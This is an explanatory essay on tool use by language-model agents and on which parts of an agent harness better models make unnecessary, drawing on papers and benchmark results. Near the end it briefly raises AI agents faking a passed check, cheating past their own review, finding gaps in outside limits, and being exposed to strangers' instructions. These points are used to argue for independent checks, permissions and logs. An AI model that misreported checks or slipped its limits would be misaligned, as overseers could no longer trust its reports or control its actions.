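*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) makes a mathematical case for looking facts up by comparing a model that memorises facts with one that queries a database. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026 under the title *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

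A fact here gives the value of one attribute for one name, such as a person's birthplace. Suppose there are $|N|$ names, and attribute $a$ has $|V_a|$ possible values. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ possible settings, and it needs a different setting for every possible set of facts. It follows that

$$P \ge \frac{|N|}{b}\sum_a \log_2 |V_a|.$$

In the paper's experiments, each person had a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). Together, the four facts take about 31 bits to store. Houliston and colleagues cite earlier measurements suggesting that a language model can in practice store around 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the facts about one person take about 16 parameters, and those about a million people take about 16 million.

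A model that looks facts up can stay the same size however many people there are. The proof builds one that works as follows:

1. It recognises the attribute from the fixed wording of the question, such as "Where was ... born?"
2. It writes the beginning of a database query for that attribute.
3. It copies the person's name from the question into the query.
4. It copies the value that the database returns into its answer.

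A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, can do this with eight processing blocks. The number of parameters it needs depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of names or values. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it.

To test that, the researchers trained very small models, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, and looked for the smallest one that recalled 95% of the facts. Models that memorised needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact. Models with a database needed no more parameters beyond around 1,000 facts. Below that number, these models also mostly memorised, and they did badly with a database they hadn't seen. They learned the general method only when the training data contained enough different facts.

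When the researchers taught new facts to larger, existing models, with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters, the models got worse at a general language test, and the smaller ones got worse the most. Learning to query the database had almost no effect on the test score and took fewer than 20 training steps. The advantage of memorising facts is that the model can answer without the cost and delay of a tool call.

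The bound assumes that facts are unrelated. Models needed fewer parameters when the researchers made members of a family share a birthplace, an address and an occupation, and much real knowledge has similar patterns. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could also hold those four facts for about 64 billion people, so it could easily hold the accounts department's ledger.

The invoice agent's ledger keeps changing, which is a better reason to look things up than the model's limited capacity to memorise. A model that had memorised the ledger would be out of date after the next payment and need retraining. The model in the proof works with any database in the right format, including the updated ledger.

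### Answers that text alone almost never reaches

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, make a similar argument about whole solutions. Suppose a task requires a random 128-bit value that only a tool can supply. A model with the tool gets the value in one call. Without it, the model has to guess, and its chance of being right is $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. If a model with the tool writes a complete correct solution with probability $p$, the same model without it does so with probability

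$$p \times 2^{-128}.$$

More training wouldn't help, because reinforcement learning would have no successful attempts to reward.

The proof is correct, but it concerns missing information more than weak reasoning, because no amount of reasoning can reveal a random value. Lin and Xu use random values as an idealised version of the output of a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any data into a fixed-length code that looks random. But SHA-256 is a published procedure, so a model that made no mistakes could compute it by writing out each step.

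The same paper makes a second argument, about length, that does cover calculation. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. If a model wrote out each check in ten tokens, it would need 100 million tokens, a hundred times the context window of Claude Fable 5. This argument applies only where every step is necessary. For example, a formula gives the sum of the first ten million whole numbers in one line, so a model doesn't need to add them one by one.

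Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems and compared it with a text-only version. Each version made 256 attempts at each of 512 hard problems. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the Python version and 1.8% only by the text-only version. The Python version was about 9 percentage points ahead even on problems that depend mainly on insight, where it often used short programs to test a guess before trying to prove it.

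Some of this lead may come from training. The text-only model appears to have been the original Qwen3-8B, without the extra reinforcement learning. Both versions also had a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, which hurts a model that has to write out its calculations.

### Keeping track of exact steps

A model may fail at a long calculation well before it runs out of space. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this in *The Deterministic Horizon* with puzzles in which a model must put a row of up to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. The simple method of repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order always works. The model only has to remember the current arrangement, but one mistake spoils every step after it.

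The simple formula for long tasks, $p^n$, assumes a constant error rate. Guo and colleagues let the rate rise with each step, from $e_0$ by an amount $g$ per step, so that the chance of $d$ steps without an error is at most about

$$e^{-e_0 d - g d^2/2}.$$

The estimates for GPT-4o are $e_0 = 0.02$ and $g = 0.001$. With these values, the chance of success falls to 50% at 22 steps, compared with 35 if the error rate had stayed at 2%. It falls to 95% between two and three steps.

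Across 12 models, accuracy fell to 50% on puzzles that needed between 19 and 31 swaps. The table shows the percentage solved among puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps.

| Model | Text only | Told how many swaps to make | With a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 22.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8 | 33.4 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 34.2 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 93.6 |
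| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7 | 45.9 | 93.1 |

Encouraging the models to reason for longer raised scores by about one point at most. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length added 0.9 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that the limit lies in the design of transformers, which have to keep finding the current arrangement among a growing number of earlier ones.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The researchers trained only one model, and it was small. The spread of attention they measured in models accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that their theory requires. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 kept a running total through 2,176 additions, so a horizon of 19 to 31 steps can't apply to every task or every transformer.

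The solver found the complete answer. The model only had to pass it the puzzle and copy the result, but still failed on 6–24% of the puzzles. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an exact solver shows the most a tool could add. GPT-4o's accuracy on tasks drawn from the programming benchmark SWE-bench rose from 24% to 86% with an exact solver, but working programmers don't have such a solver.

### Exact rules, inside or outside

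A solver of this kind belongs to symbolic AI, the older tradition of programs that follow explicit rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with such programs. In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus counts the code interpreters that o3 and Grok 4 call as the missing symbolic part. The computer scientist Henry Kautz had already described this arrangement in *The Third AI Summer* (2022). His classification of ways to combine neural and symbolic AI includes neural systems that call a symbolic reasoner when they need one.

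The description fits, but it doesn't settle who was right. In classic symbolic AI, people wrote the rules, whereas a current agent has learned from data to write its own program, decide when to run it and interpret the result. Someone who believes in learning can fairly count that as support for their view. Marcus's view also doesn't depend on the symbolic program being a separate tool, because exact rules would be just as symbolic if they ran inside the network.

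Researchers have built transformers that run programs themselves, without calling a tool. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose a transformer's parameters by hand so that it worked like a simple computer. Its input holds a program, some memory and a scratch area. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction, and the output becomes the next input. A network of no more than 13 layers can run a calculator or invert a matrix, however long the program. Turkcan's *Loom* (2026) extended the design from one type of instruction to 22. That network has 4.7 million parameters, none of them learned, and can run a Sudoku solver of 284 instructions.

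Percepta's transformer, from March 2026, works more like a language model because it writes its calculation out as text. It runs a program in these steps:

1. An ordinary compiler turns a program in the language C into WebAssembly, a set of basic instructions such as "add".
2. The instructions enter the transformer's context as tokens.
3. The transformer writes the effect of each instruction, in at most five tokens.
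4. When it needs a stored value, it looks back to the place where it last wrote that value.

The last step normally gets slower as the text grows, because a transformer compares its current position with every earlier one. Percepta made the comparison simple enough for a shortcut. Each memory address $j$ gets a pair of numbers, $(2j, -j^2)$, and a search for address $i$ uses the pair $(i, 1)$. (Percepta's article leaves out the minus sign, without which the method fails.) Multiplying the pairs term by term and adding gives

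$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2,$$

which is highest when $j = i$. Because each address is a point on a plane, a geometric method can find the highest score without checking them all. The time for each search then grows with the logarithm of the length of the text.

The transformer writes more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. It solved a famously hard Sudoku correctly in under three minutes, and Tzamos reports that it can run for millions of steps. These results counter the claim that transformers can't do long exact calculations at all. They also weaken Lin and Xu's argument about length, since writing out millions of steps becomes practical if each step takes little enough compute.

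Percepta's network does not show that a model such as Claude or GPT could do the same. Percepta generated its parameters from a program, and it has only seven small layers. Tzamos leaves open how capable a large language model would be if it had to use the same simplified comparisons. Giannou and colleagues likewise warn that their construction has nothing in common with how people train real language models. In *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer can carry out many algorithms from its prompt without changing its parameters, but this proof too concerns what suitable parameters could do.

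Training a network to run programs itself may be the hard part. In *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, @austegard.com describes a small reconstruction of Percepta's idea; an AI agent programmed it and wrote it up. With parameters set directly, the network matched an ordinary interpreter on every test program. A network that the agent trained instead learned to fetch the right two numbers but not to add them reliably. This was a hobby project without a GPU, so it is weak evidence about what a large laboratory could train.

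Another approach is to let a model practise with a tool and gradually take the tool away. In *Improving Tool Internalization for Small Models*, a student project at Stanford, Bohacek and Zhang tried this on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They report that a small model kept most of the tool's benefit. One number game can't show whether the method would work for calculation in general.

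Even if a model could execute programs without tools, a builder might not want it to. At five tokens per instruction, Percepta's transformer executes about 6,000 instructions a second, while an ordinary processor core executes billions. Percepta mainly argues that the slower speed is worth accepting for transparency, because every step appears in the model's own output. But an interpreter can also keep a log, and it takes very little computation to run.

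### The same model with and without tools

Results from general models show that both sides have a point. They have become much better without tools, and tools still help them.

In 2023, Schick and colleagues tested models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and found that larger models answered more questions unaided but also used tools better, so the gap between scores with and without tools stayed large. Models with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained little from most tools. All of these models are tiny by current standards, but the gap hasn't closed since. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40% without tools and 53% with them when Anthropic released it in February 2026.

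In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools. The 21-point rise between the two models is larger than the 13 points tools added for Opus 4.6, so most of the recent progress on this test probably doesn't come from giving models tools they had lacked. Some of the gain from tools may also come from search finding pages that discuss the question, which is less impressive than working out the answer.

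Tools can also help models solve puzzles. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once the puzzles passed a certain size. The following month, Song, Yue and Zhang reported in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* that they had retested the puzzles with a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. With these tools, reasoning models did better than similar models without reasoning at every level of difficulty.

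The two studies measured different abilities. The Towers of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves. A model without tools has to write each one correctly, while a model with Python can write a few lines of code that print them all. The retest therefore shows that the models could state the method, but Apple's test had not separated this from carrying it out. The difference matters a great deal for judging whether a model can reason, but is irrelevant to someone who only needs the list of moves.

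The best evidence for the workaround view comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to VentureBeat, Google DeepMind's earlier olympiad system needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language and interpret its output. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. It scored 35 out of 42 points, which Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced as an official gold-medal result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

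An experimental OpenAI model got the same score on the same problems. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said it had worked under the contestants' rules, with no tools or internet (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). OpenAI ran the test itself, and three former medallists graded the proofs, according to The Decoder.

In a single year, formal translation went from necessary to optional. But olympiad problems suit a model working without tools, because they contain all the information needed, depend more on insight than on long calculation, and are designed to be solved without a computer. The results are weak evidence about tasks that require ten million checks or current information, such as this morning's bank balance.

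Tools can also make a model's work harder to judge. Megagon Labs describes a study in which tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 points, but judges more often preferred the reasoning of models without tools. Models with tools tended to treat a tool's output as the answer and skip the justification. This may not matter for an invoice total, since anyone can rerun the query, but it matters for a proof, where the justification is the result.

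### Who checks a proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half.

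A computer can do the checking instead, because the proof is written in Lean, a language whose checker accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and the steps before it, whether a person or a model wrote it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that they certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes separate computer checks that also confirmed the proof, and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

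People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean can't check this. But since Lean checks the proof, they only have to read the statement and a few definitions rather than all 17 million lines of the proof.

While a model searches for a proof, a proof checker can reject a bad step immediately. Better models may need less of this help, as the olympiad results suggest. The checker also gives other people a reason to believe the finished proof, which becomes more valuable as models improve, since better models can produce proofs too long for anyone to read.

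Moving Lean inside the model would lose this second benefit. Even if Percepta's method worked perfectly and Claude could run the checker within its own network, a reader would see only Claude's report that the proof had passed. The reader would have to trust that Claude had run the checker and hadn't just written what a successful check looks like. Running Lean on another computer removes the need for that trust.

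### What could move inside a model

Calculation is the job that models are most likely to take over from tools. Nothing in principle prevents a transformer from calculating exactly, and models already do far more calculation unaided than GPT-3 could. They may never take over the longest calculations because of the computing cost. An agent that adds up three invoices can probably do without a calculator, but removing it from an agent that adds up 30,000 would risk errors and save very little.

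A model can also learn stable facts in training instead of looking them up, and it already knows many of them. For example, it doesn't need a search engine to explain what "net 30" means on an invoice. Larger models have room for more such facts, although rare ones may not be worth the training. The model must also recognize which facts it knows well enough to answer without a tool, and Wu and colleagues' tests of when models call a tool suggest that this problem is far from solved.

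Training can't keep a model up to date on current prices. A company could retrain its model every hour, but it would still have to get the prices from somewhere, and the model would still be up to an hour out of date. Retraining would also be slower and more expensive than looking the prices up. The same goes for private or newly created information, such as the email in which a customer disputes a bill.

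A model also needs something outside itself to act on the world. A payment happens when a bank changes its records, and a model can only send the bank a request. Better models might send that request without a schema or a purpose-built function, for example by using the bank's website as a customer does. The website would then be the tool, and using it would still require permissions, limits and a log, whatever it was called.

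An independent check must, by definition, be outside the model. A model can find many of its own mistakes, and better models find more, but its own review can still miss a misread instruction or cheating. A test that runs in other software, on records the model can't edit, doesn't have that weakness.

If all the calculation and stable knowledge moved inside the model, the invoice agent could give up its calculator and most of its web searches. It would still need to query the ledger, read customers' emails and save its drafts, and these are the tools that give it access to private data, expose it to strangers' instructions and let it change things. Someone would also still want a separate program to compare the drafts with the ledger in the morning. A model that needed fewer tools would be cheaper and simpler to run, but most of the risks would remain.

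## How much surrounding software better models make unnecessary

Even an agent that always needs access to the ledger may eventually not need software that tells it how to do the job. Many harnesses contain a planner that divides the work into steps, a router that sends easy requests to a cheaper model, and a summariser that condenses old text. Developers built many of these parts because earlier models handled long jobs badly. If the next model plans well by itself, a company that spent six months building a planner will have wasted most of that work, and keeping the planner may make the new model perform worse.

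### The bitter lesson

People who expect harnesses to shrink often cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off, and methods based on search or learning overtook it as computation became cheaper.

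A planner is built-in knowledge of this kind, because it contains its developer's idea of how to do the job. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, applied the argument to harnesses in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He predicted that much of what developers were building would "eventually be washed away by scale". Before reasoning models, developers wrote software that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models then did the same from a single question, and the extra software often made their results worse. Brown expected routers to disappear too, but he said this could be wrong and that developers should use whatever helps their product now.

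OpenAI sells models, so it benefits if developers rely on the model instead of other companies' software. Brown's examples are also narrower than the slogan. In the same interview, he was happy for a chess-playing model to call a tool that checks whether a move is legal, and he pointed out that a robot can't undo breaking something. The prediction is about software that does the model's thinking for it. Sutton's argument doesn't apply to a spending limit, because the limit doesn't encode assumptions about how to process invoices.

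### The case for a lasting harness

Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, makes the opposing case. Gu, a researcher at Berkeley, writes an agent's performance over a task of length $H$ as

$$P_H = \Phi(R, M, C, S, O, G).$$

$R$ is the quality of the model's reasoning, and $M$ is the quality of its stored memory. $C$ is how the harness assembles the context, $S$ is how it selects tools and sub-agents, $O$ is the loop that runs them, and $G$ is how it checks results and controls permissions. Better models mainly improve $R$. Gu argues that once models are good enough, the other five may limit what an agent achieves on long tasks.

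The equation organises the argument, but as Gu acknowledges, it can't be used to measure anything because $\Phi$ has no formula and the factors overlap. The paper compares the designs of three harnesses, including Gu's own CheetahClaws, but doesn't test how much any part contributes.

Gu's reply to the bitter lesson is more persuasive. Suppose an agent's notes say which file loads a program's data, and someone later moves that code. The note is now out of date, but nothing in its wording shows this. A stronger model may check the note more often, but it can't tell how old the note is unless something recorded the date. Similarly, a stronger model may misuse a broad permission less often, but someone still has to decide what the agent may do and keep a record of what it did.

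This reply applies better to permissions and records than to context. Gu concedes that a stronger model can make up for a badly assembled context, as we would expect if Brown is right.

### The same model in different harnesses

The clearest sign that harnesses matter comes from tests that run the same model in different harnesses. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In December 2025, its Princeton developers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their harness, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code.

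| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Nicholas Carlini submitted the Claude Code results. He is a researcher at Anthropic, which makes both Claude Code and the models. The Princeton group verified his results and then corrected grading errors, which raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. The fair comparison is still between 78% and 42%, because both scores come from the uncorrected grading.

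The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists one run for each of these results, and the percentages are out of 45 tasks. The gap for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is probably too large to be due to chance. The gap for Opus 4.1 is in the opposite direction and is only four tasks.

The Princeton group suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The second explanation, which would be a case of the bitter lesson, fits Opus 4.1's better score in CORE-Agent but not the older Sonnet 4's better score in Claude Code. Nobody has tested the two explanations separately.

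METR, which sells neither models nor harnesses, found no such advantage. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the two products with METR's default harnesses. One default is the plain ReAct loop, and the other calls an adviser sub-agent for strategy before every action. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 beat the defaults.

Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on one test compared with CORE-Agent, but didn't improve its time horizon on another compared with METR's default harnesses. The tasks differ, but CORE-Agent may also have been a poor match for Opus 4.5 in a way that METR's defaults were not. If so, much of the 36-point gap between Claude Code and CORE-Agent comes from an unsuitable harness, and a plain one might have closed most of it.

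A model developer's own harness plausibly has an advantage, because the developer can train the model in it. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, an essay from May 2026, argues that a model in another company's harness has to use an interface it wasn't trained on. But the essay also cites a benchmark result in which Opus 4.5 scored 59.1% in Letta Code, another company's harness, and 41.6% in Claude Code, its developer's own.

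Added parts can also raise a score. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, reports that LangChain raised its programming agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the 13.7 points are about 12 tasks. LangChain read the records of failed runs and added parts to prevent the failures:

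- instructions to plan, build, test and then fix the work
- a checklist that stops the agent from finishing before it has compared its work with the task
- a map of the folders and installed programs at the start
- warnings about the time remaining
- a message suggesting a new approach after many edits to the same file.

LangChain also changed how much the model reasoned. The agent scored 53.9% with maximum reasoning throughout, because it ran out of time, and 63.6% with the next level down. For the final score, it used the maximum for planning and checking and the lower level for building. The choice of reasoning level alone moved the score by up to 12.6 points, nearly as much as the whole reported gain. This choice matters less in work without strict time limits.

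LangChain improved the harness by studying failures on the same benchmark it used to report the gain. Trivedy mentions no test on separate tasks, so the gain on new work could be much smaller. LangChain also sells LangSmith, the product that recorded the runs, and its business depends partly on people improving harnesses. Trivedy still expects the guardrails to "almost surely dissolve over time".

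Some harness work follows Sutton's advice. Meta-Harness replaces the engineer's judgement about what the harness should contain with an automatic search for a better harness, which can use more computation. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that Meta-Harness reached 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.6 and beat hand-built alternatives.

### When the model improves too

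In CORE-Bench results for older and newer models run in the same two harnesses, switching harnesses made more difference to the newer models. The gap between harnesses rose from 6 of 45 tasks for Sonnet 4 to 8 for Sonnet 4.5, and from 4 for Opus 4.1 to 16 for Opus 4.5. If better models needed less from their harness, the gap should have shrunk. This is only a rough check, and any tuning of the 4.5 models for Claude Code would also widen the gap.

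Some features of a harness probably help any model. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. These features let the model continue from its earlier reasoning, but don't tell it how to solve a puzzle. A better model would also lose that reasoning if the harness discarded it.

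McAteer also cites Harness-Bench, in which one model's scores on 106 tasks ranged from 52.4 to 76.2 across harnesses, and concludes that "half the agent is the harness". The range doesn't support that fraction, because its size depends on how bad the worst harness was, and a test with one model can't show how much a different model would have changed the scores.

### What happened when developers removed parts

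The hosting company Vercel built an agent, d0, that answers its employees' questions by writing SQL. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes replacing most of the harness. The published code shows 17 tools before the change, including ones that searched for tables, planned the query and checked its syntax. The new version had two tools. One runs shell commands on files that describe the company's data, and the other runs the SQL.

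Vercel reports that on a test of five questions, success rose from 80% to 100%, average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds, and token use fell by 37%. More than half of the time saved came from the one question the old agent failed. The reported step counts are inconsistent, with an average of about 12 steps for the old agent but 100 steps on that question alone. Vercel also sells the sandbox that the new version runs in.

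The case is still instructive, but it shows less about better models than people often assume. Both versions in the published code use Claude Opus 4.5, and Vercel gives no results for an older model, so the removed tools may never have helped. Vercel also kept the human knowledge in the files, which define each measure and explain how the tables join. It warns that an agent with badly documented data would only produce "faster bad queries". For the invoice agent, such a file would have to include the fact that the accounts department records payments a week late, because no model could infer that from the table.

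The agent had fewer tools but not less access, because a shell can run any command its environment allows, while a tool that searches for tables can do only that. The sandbox now has to set limits that the narrow tools used to set. *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Vercel's later work with the testing company Braintrust, also qualifies the result. It found that SQL was still the most direct way to get well-structured data and used fewer tokens, while shell commands were useful for exploring files and checking answers.

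Manus, a company that sells a general-purpose agent, had rebuilt its harness four times by July 2025, according to *Context Engineering for AI Agents* by its co-founder Ji (2025). In *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, from October, Ji put the number at five since the product's launch in March and said that the biggest improvements had all come from simplifying. Ji gave no measurements, so this is an experienced developer's judgement.

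In July, Ji recommended having the agent keep rewriting a to-do list so that its goals stayed near the end of the context, but by October, Ji said this wasted a lot of the agent's turns. Better models weren't the only reason for the rebuilds. MCP also forced a new design, because it let customers connect any number of tools. Manus still kept a good deal of structure, with 10 to 20 basic functions, ready-made command-line programs and access to outside services. Ji wrote in July that no amount of raw capability replaces "memory, environment, and feedback".

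Developers can also keep parts of the surrounding software after models stop needing them. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* describes a research agent by Lance Martin of LangChain. Its 2024 version gave each section of a report to a separate worker because models couldn't yet call tools reliably. Models could do so by the next version, but Martin kept the parallel writing, and the sections didn't fit together. The reports improved once a single final step wrote the whole text. McAteer reports that Anthropic deleted 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions, and it had already dropped context resets as its models improved.

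### Why each part exists

Sorting the parts of a harness by purpose helps reconcile these cases. Some parts make up for a weakness of the model, some connect it to the world, and some limit or record what it does.

| Part | Reason for it | Likely effect of a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, loop detector, reminder to test | Weakness of the model | Developers can remove it |
| Router to a cheaper model | Cost, and weakness of the cheaper model | It stays only while it saves money |
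| Compaction and notes | Limited context, and no memory between calls | The model decides what to keep, and the harness still stores it |
| Tools and connections to data | Connection to the world | Fewer and more general tools |
| Permissions, sandbox, spending limits, approval | Limits on actions | The settings may loosen, but the part stays |
| Logs and outside tests | Record and independent check | No reduction |

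Many parts of the surrounding software combine a decision with a mechanism. Compaction, for example, requires deciding what matters, storing it, and starting a new context. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows in this way, which moves more of the decision into the model but leaves the storage outside it. Similarly, a larger and more reliable context reduces the need to delegate reading to sub-agents, but ten sub-agents can still read ten customers' emails sooner than one agent can.

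The table's fifth row is the most disputed. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* argues that outside limits are a poor substitute for good training, because a capable agent will eventually find a gap in them. On this view, developers should correct bad behaviour during training, and a well-trained model needs fewer restrictions. Yet it also recommends narrow permissions, approval steps and logs for any agent that acts on real systems.

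Good training makes a harmful action less likely, while an outside limit such as a read-only account makes some harmful actions impossible. McAteer argues that moving permissions into the model would eliminate them, because the model would then decide whether to obey. The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to rely on that decision.

A builder can test each part of the surrounding software by asking whether the company would still want it if a skilled and careful person did the job. An experienced bookkeeper doesn't need a reminder to check for a second page of invoices, but does need a login to the ledger. Many companies also require a second signature on large payments, however good their staff are.

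### What to build, and when to delete it

The sorting suggests starting the invoice agent with a plain loop, a read-only query tool, a way to read emails and a way to save drafts. The builder should add a corrective part only when trajectories show a repeated failure that it would prevent, and should write down that failure. If the agent keeps retrying the same empty query, a loop detector is worth spending an afternoon on, but it should be easy to switch off. *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* calls this approach "build to delete", and Brown advises developers not to spend six months on something a new model might replace within that time.

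Facts about the company belong in documents and data descriptions, where any model can read them. A file that lists the different spellings of Lyon will still be useful after a change of model, but hand-written steps for handling them may not be. Test cases, connections and logs also stay useful, so they are worth spending most of a builder's spare time on.

When a new model arrives, the builder can rerun the company's own test with each corrective part switched off. Comparing the model developer's harness with a plain one is also worthwhile, because the results from Princeton and METR don't show which generally performs better.

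Ji suggests a way to look further ahead, which is to keep the harness fixed and switch between a weaker and a stronger model. A harness that gains a lot from the stronger model is more likely to suit next year's. With invented success rates, the results might be:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate harness | 72% | 76% |
| Plain harness | 58% | 84% |

A company that runs the weaker model should keep the elaborate harness for now but expect to replace it, because the stronger model scores 26 points higher than the weaker one in the plain harness and only 4 points higher in the elaborate one. On 60 invoices, the gap between 76% and 84% is only about five cases, so the builder should repeat the runs and read the cases where the two harnesses disagree before deleting anything.

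The same method can't justify removing a limit. If an approval step blocks nothing in 60 test cases, the builder still knows almost nothing about the risk of rare destructive mistakes. A builder can drop a planner because the agent did equally well without it, but needs a different reason to let the agent delete the ledger.
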